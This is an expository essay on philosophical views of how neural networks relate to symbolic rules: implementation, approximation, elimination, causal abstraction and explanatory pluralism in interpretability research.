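Fodor and Pylyshyn did not object to neural networks as an account of how a brain implements a classical symbol system. They compared the brain to the VAX, a popular computer of the time. A VAX is a network in which excitation passes between elements that behave roughly like threshold units, but it processes representations by running a program step by step. Similarly, a model of the molecules in rock does not replace geology's account of rivers and mountains. If neural networks implement symbol systems in this way, the symbolic description of the mind is exact at its own level, and the details of the network matter to psychology about as much as biochemistry does.

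Connectionists replied that symbolic rules are too rigid, because a rule either applies or doesn't, while people cope with incomplete information and perform gradually worse under pressure. Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that behaviour depends on both the symbol system and the physical medium that runs it, so strict rules can produce variable behaviour if the signals are noisy or if a graded quantity determines which rule applies. They added that a classical machine has to store its symbols explicitly but can have its rules wired in, so failing to find an explicitly stored rule in a network is no evidence that the network isn't classical.

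This reply makes the implementation view difficult to refute, because its supporters can blame almost any error on the medium. The reply works less well for a network running on a computer. Apart from small rounding differences, such a network computes the same activations every time it receives the same input, so noise cannot explain a recurring error. Supporters would have to trace the error to a limit such as the number of layers, or accept that the network follows a different rule.

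### Approximation

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, argued that symbolic rules relate to networks as classical mechanics relates to quantum mechanics. He distinguished a conceptual level, which uses the concepts people consciously apply to a task, from a subconceptual level of individual units. The conceptual description of a conventional program is exact, so it can be used to predict the program's behaviour without considering the levels below. Only the subconceptual description is exact for a network, and the conceptual one is a good approximation when the network models someone consciously following a rule but a rough one when it models intuition, such as a fluent speaker's understanding of a sentence.

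Smolensky's main example is a network that answers questions about an electric circuit. If a 12-volt battery drives a current through resistors of 2 and 4 ohms in series, the current is 2 amps and the voltages across the resistors are 4 and 8 volts. Raising the second resistance to 10 ohms reduces the current to 1 amp and changes the voltages to 2 and 10. The network represents only the direction of such changes. One group of units represents whether each quantity has gone up, gone down or stayed the same. Each unit in another group represents a combination of changes that the laws of physics allow, such as "same resistance, less current, less voltage". A question fixes some of the changes, and the units then adjust one another hundreds of times until the network settles on the rest.

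No part of the network contains Ohm's law, which relates voltage, current and resistance. But if the question has only one right answer and the network has unlimited time, it always finds that answer, as if it were applying the law. It also settles parts of the solution in much the same order as a symbolic program would.

The differences appear when the input is contradictory or incomplete, or when time is short. Suppose the input specifies that the second resistance rose, the battery and the first resistor stayed the same, and the current rose. No state of the circuit fits all of this. In standard logic, any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so a simple symbolic reasoner could deduce anything. The network settles into a state that satisfies as many of the constraints as possible, even if that state violates Ohm's law. With too little information, it settles into one of the states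 that fit, and with too little time, it is more likely to make a mistake. Smolensky's view therefore predicts that errors will be most common where constraints conflict or time is short, and that wrong answers will usually be partly right. Fodor and Pylyshyn doubted that networks had this advantage in general, and cited a connectionist model of language that failed quite unnaturally when given incomplete information.

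Smolensky thought that the symbols themselves were approximate too. In his example, subtracting a network's representation of a cup without coffee from its representation of a cup with coffee might leave features such as "hot liquid" and "brown liquid touching porcelain". Starting with a can of coffee would leave different features, with no porcelain. The network then has a family of similar patterns for coffee instead of a single symbol that recurs unchanged. The formula that McCoy and colleagues fitted to language models is closer to the classical picture in this respect, because it uses the same vector for a word wherever the word occurs. Its success suggests that context changes the symbols less than the coffee example implies, at least in short and fairly simple texts.

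### Elimination

An eliminativist about something denies that it exists. Most people are eliminativists about witches. The philosophers Patricia and Paul Churchland expected neuroscience to show that beliefs and desires don't exist either.

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) used neural networks to argue for this conclusion. They started from the common-sense idea that beliefs are separate states, each with its own meaning and effects. Suppose a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. Either belief would be enough to show him that the butler is lying, and common sense assumes that there is a fact about which one Clouseau used.

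Ramsey and colleagues then trained a network with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit to classify 16 statements, such as "Dogs have fur", as true or false. Its output was above 0.9 for every true statement and below 0.1 for every false one. It also correctly classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false, though neither was in its training data. Each answer depended on many of the same weights, so they thought it made no sense to ask whether what the network had learned about one statement had contributed to an answer. When they trained another network on the same statements plus one more, the weights differed throughout, and no identifiable part held the extra statement. They concluded that if human memory works like this, which they did not claim, beliefs as people ordinarily understand them do not exist.

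Stich had already made a similar argument against mental symbols in *From connectionism to eliminativism*, a 1988 reply to Smolensky. If symbolic rules are only approximately true, they are false, just as classical mechanics is false if quantum mechanics is right. A false theory can still be about real things. Ptolemy was wrong about how the planets move, but the planets exist. Caloric, the fluid that some eighteenth-century chemists identified with heat, does not exist, because nothing in the motion of molecules is much like a fluid. Stich thought mental symbols were more like caloric than like planets, because networks contain no separate items that can be added, removed or rearranged as symbols can. He accepted that this was a judgment call, since nobody has a general rule for deciding when a new theory shows that the things an old one described don't exist.

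Temperature is a better comparison for at least some of the symbols in networks. Ramsey and colleagues say it survived a change of theory, because physicists identified it with the average kinetic energy of molecules. No single molecule has a temperature. Similarly, no single unit in the letter-reversing network stands for the first letter, but changing that letter in the activations still has the right effect on the answer. So a symbol being spread over many units is not a good reason to deny that it exists. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* makes the related point that tables and chairs do not stop existing just because a theory has no place for middle-sized objects.

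This reply is stronger for what a network represents about its current input than for what it has stored. Researchers can change one word in GPT-OSS's activations and usually get the predicted answer, so those representations are separate enough to have their own effects. But the argument from the 16 statements is about knowledge stored in the weights. Researchers have begun to split weights into pieces that they can remove separately, but isolating a piece that responds to the word "it" doesn't show that they can isolate a belief that dogs have fur.

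### A letter between A and B

The letter-reversing network can also show how the three views differ over borderline cases. It represents A as 1, B as 2 and C as 3. Suppose the first letter is C and the second input is 1.5, halfway between A and B. The activations are (4.5, 1.5), and changing the sign of the second gives (4.5, −1.5), which represents 1.5 followed by C. The arithmetic predicts this result exactly, but the rule "swap the two letters" does not cover a value between two letters.

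| View | The halfway letter | A mistake that recurs on one pair of letters |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation | A working system avoids such states or ignores them, as a chip ignores 2.5 volts | Something interfered with the rule, or the network follows another rule |
| Approximation | Later steps respond partly as they would to A and partly as they would to B | The rule is a poor guide here, and the activations explain why |
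| Elimination | There is no fact about which letter it is | The same weights explain right and wrong answers, without any rule |

A researcher could test the first two predictions by moving an activation gradually from A to B. If the output stays at A and then switches suddenly to B, the network treats the letters as distinct types. If the output changes smoothly, the discrete description is only approximate. Dai and colleagues found a smooth decline when they moved a city's activations across the grid, which is what Smolensky's view predicts. Other kinds of variable may behave differently, and a network may use graded values in its middle layers and still output a discrete token.

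### A simple algorithm with exceptions

Causal abstraction gives "approximately" a measurable meaning. An algorithm approximately abstracts a network if most interventions on the algorithm have effects that correspond to those of matching interventions on the network. But when a simple algorithm misses some cases, a more complicated one may fit them all.

Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a network that performs the hierarchical equality task almost perfectly. The simple algorithm for this task compares the items in each pair and then compares the two results. The network does the same, except that it treats one particular pair of different items as the same. Suppose there are ten shapes and the network makes this mistake only when the third shape is a circle and the fourth is an oval. It then gives the wrong answer for 100 of the 10,000 possible inputs. If an experimenter swaps the result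 for the second pair between all combinations of inputs, the simple algorithm correctly predicts 99% of the outcomes. An algorithm with the extra rule "count a circle followed by an oval as the same" predicts all of them. On a strict definition of implementation, the network implements the algorithm with the extra rule and not the simple one.

Whether the network misrepresents the circle and the oval as the same depends on which algorithm we use to describe it, because a state can be wrong only in relation to what it is supposed to represent. In the simple algorithm, the variable for the second pair means "these shapes are the same", so its value is wrong for the circle and the oval. In the longer algorithm, it means "these shapes are the same, or they are a circle followed by an oval", so its value is right. The network's final answer is wrong either way, because the task determines which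 answers are correct. But only someone who has already chosen the simple algorithm can say that the mistake happened when the network compared the second pair.

The choice therefore affects whether the network's internal states represent anything. On many philosophical accounts, a state can represent something only if it can also misrepresent it. If researchers always adopted the algorithm that fitted best, they would add a rule for every mistake, and no intermediate state would be wrong.

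Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest two reasons for preferring the simple algorithm in such a case. First, the network may belong to a larger system that tends to correct the network's wrong answers, so that the simple algorithm describes what the network is moving towards. Second, a simple algorithm may better predict what the network does with new inputs, because people and neural networks both tend to learn solutions that have short descriptions. Networks also memorise answers and learn shortcuts, so this does not always hold.

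Further tests can help decide which description is better. The network might confuse circles with ovals because it compares only rough outlines. If so, it should also confuse squares with rectangles, and "compare the outlines" would be a better description than either of the other algorithms because it is short and explains the mistakes. If the network can tell squares from rectangles, and a little more training on circles and ovals removes the mistake without changing anything else, the simple algorithm with a local fault is the better description.

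The more complicated algorithm is sometimes the better explanation. An engineer who uses the network to sort machine parts needs to know about the ovals. An exception can also reveal a separate mechanism. The rule "follow the chain of variables" predicts almost every answer of Wu and colleagues' transformer, but it leaves out the shortcut the network used when the answer was on the first line. Smolensky asked for an account of where the symbolic approximation holds and why, which an average accuracy cannot provide.

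### Is there one correct decomposition?

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) argues that interpretability researchers often assume, without examination, that each network has a single true decomposition. Because of this assumption, researchers tend to treat feature splitting in sparse autoencoders, for example, as a problem, but it is one only if the network has a correct number of features.

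Williams and colleagues prefer explanatory pluralism, the view that scientists often need several models of the same system for different purposes. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules, and none of these is the only real level. A neuroscientist can treat the firing of a neuron as a single step in one explanation and explain that firing by the opening and closing of channels in the cell's membrane in another. The best decomposition of a neural network may similarly depend on whether someone wants to control its outputs, understand how it generalises or detect deception.

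The psychologist Gregory Stone had defended pluralism in a commentary printed after Stich's. He described an experiment in which people moved their attention to a rapid series of digits and tried to report the first four in order. They often got the order wrong. One description gave each digit a score for how early it seemed to come. The scores predicted the reports well but didn't explain them. Another description treated attention as a gate that opens slowly, so the earliest digits make a weaker impression. A third connected the gate to general equations for short-term memory that also applied to other experiments. Stone thought researchers would have found it very hard to go straight from the reports to the equations.

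The levels are not independent, however. He and colleagues point out that knowing what task a system performs, or how its hardware works, narrows down which algorithms it could be using. When descriptions at two levels conflict, researchers have to investigate further. Pluralists can therefore accept several descriptions of a network and still reject others.

### What pluralism rules out

Williams and colleagues propose judging decompositions by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention, rather than by how well they mirror a unique real structure. But usefulness alone is too weak a standard. Scientists who believed that heat was a fluid called caloric made increasingly accurate predictions for decades, so by that standard caloric was once as good a description as temperature is now.

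Researchers choose which question to ask, but their choice doesn't determine the result. Any causal description implies what would happen if someone changed the things it mentions, and these implications can be false. If heat were a fluid stored in objects, rubbing two of them together should eventually use it up, but friction produces heat for as long as the rubbing continues. Similarly, when Sutter and colleagues deleted the two dimensions that seemed to hold the carry in Llama's addition, the model still added almost as well. Llama therefore probably doesn't rely on those dimensions to carry, whatever an engineer's reason for asking.

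Conflicts between levels can show that a description is false. Suppose someone says that a language model chooses a verb form by first identifying whether the subject is singular or plural. Some state of the network must then carry the subject's number, and changing that state should change the verb form. If a thorough search finds no such state, that is evidence against the proposed algorithm, even if it predicts every verb form correctly.

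Two descriptions can differ in detail without disagreeing. "The network has a feature for cats" and "the network has features for Siamese and Persian cats" can both be true. The clock and the pizza, however, are conflicting accounts of how a network doing modular addition turns two points on a circle into a score. They cannot both be exactly right about the same network, though one may still be a fair approximation of a network that follows the other.

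Pluralism rules out much less if researchers can use any alignment map, because almost every algorithm for the task passes. Even under strict limits, more than one procedure can pass. Méloux and colleagues' XOR network matched two different procedures without any rotation. A pluralist can use either procedure to predict what the network will do after an intervention on the matching units. The network may follow both, in different groups of units, or deciding which one it really follows may require a stricter definition of following a procedure than causal abstraction provides.
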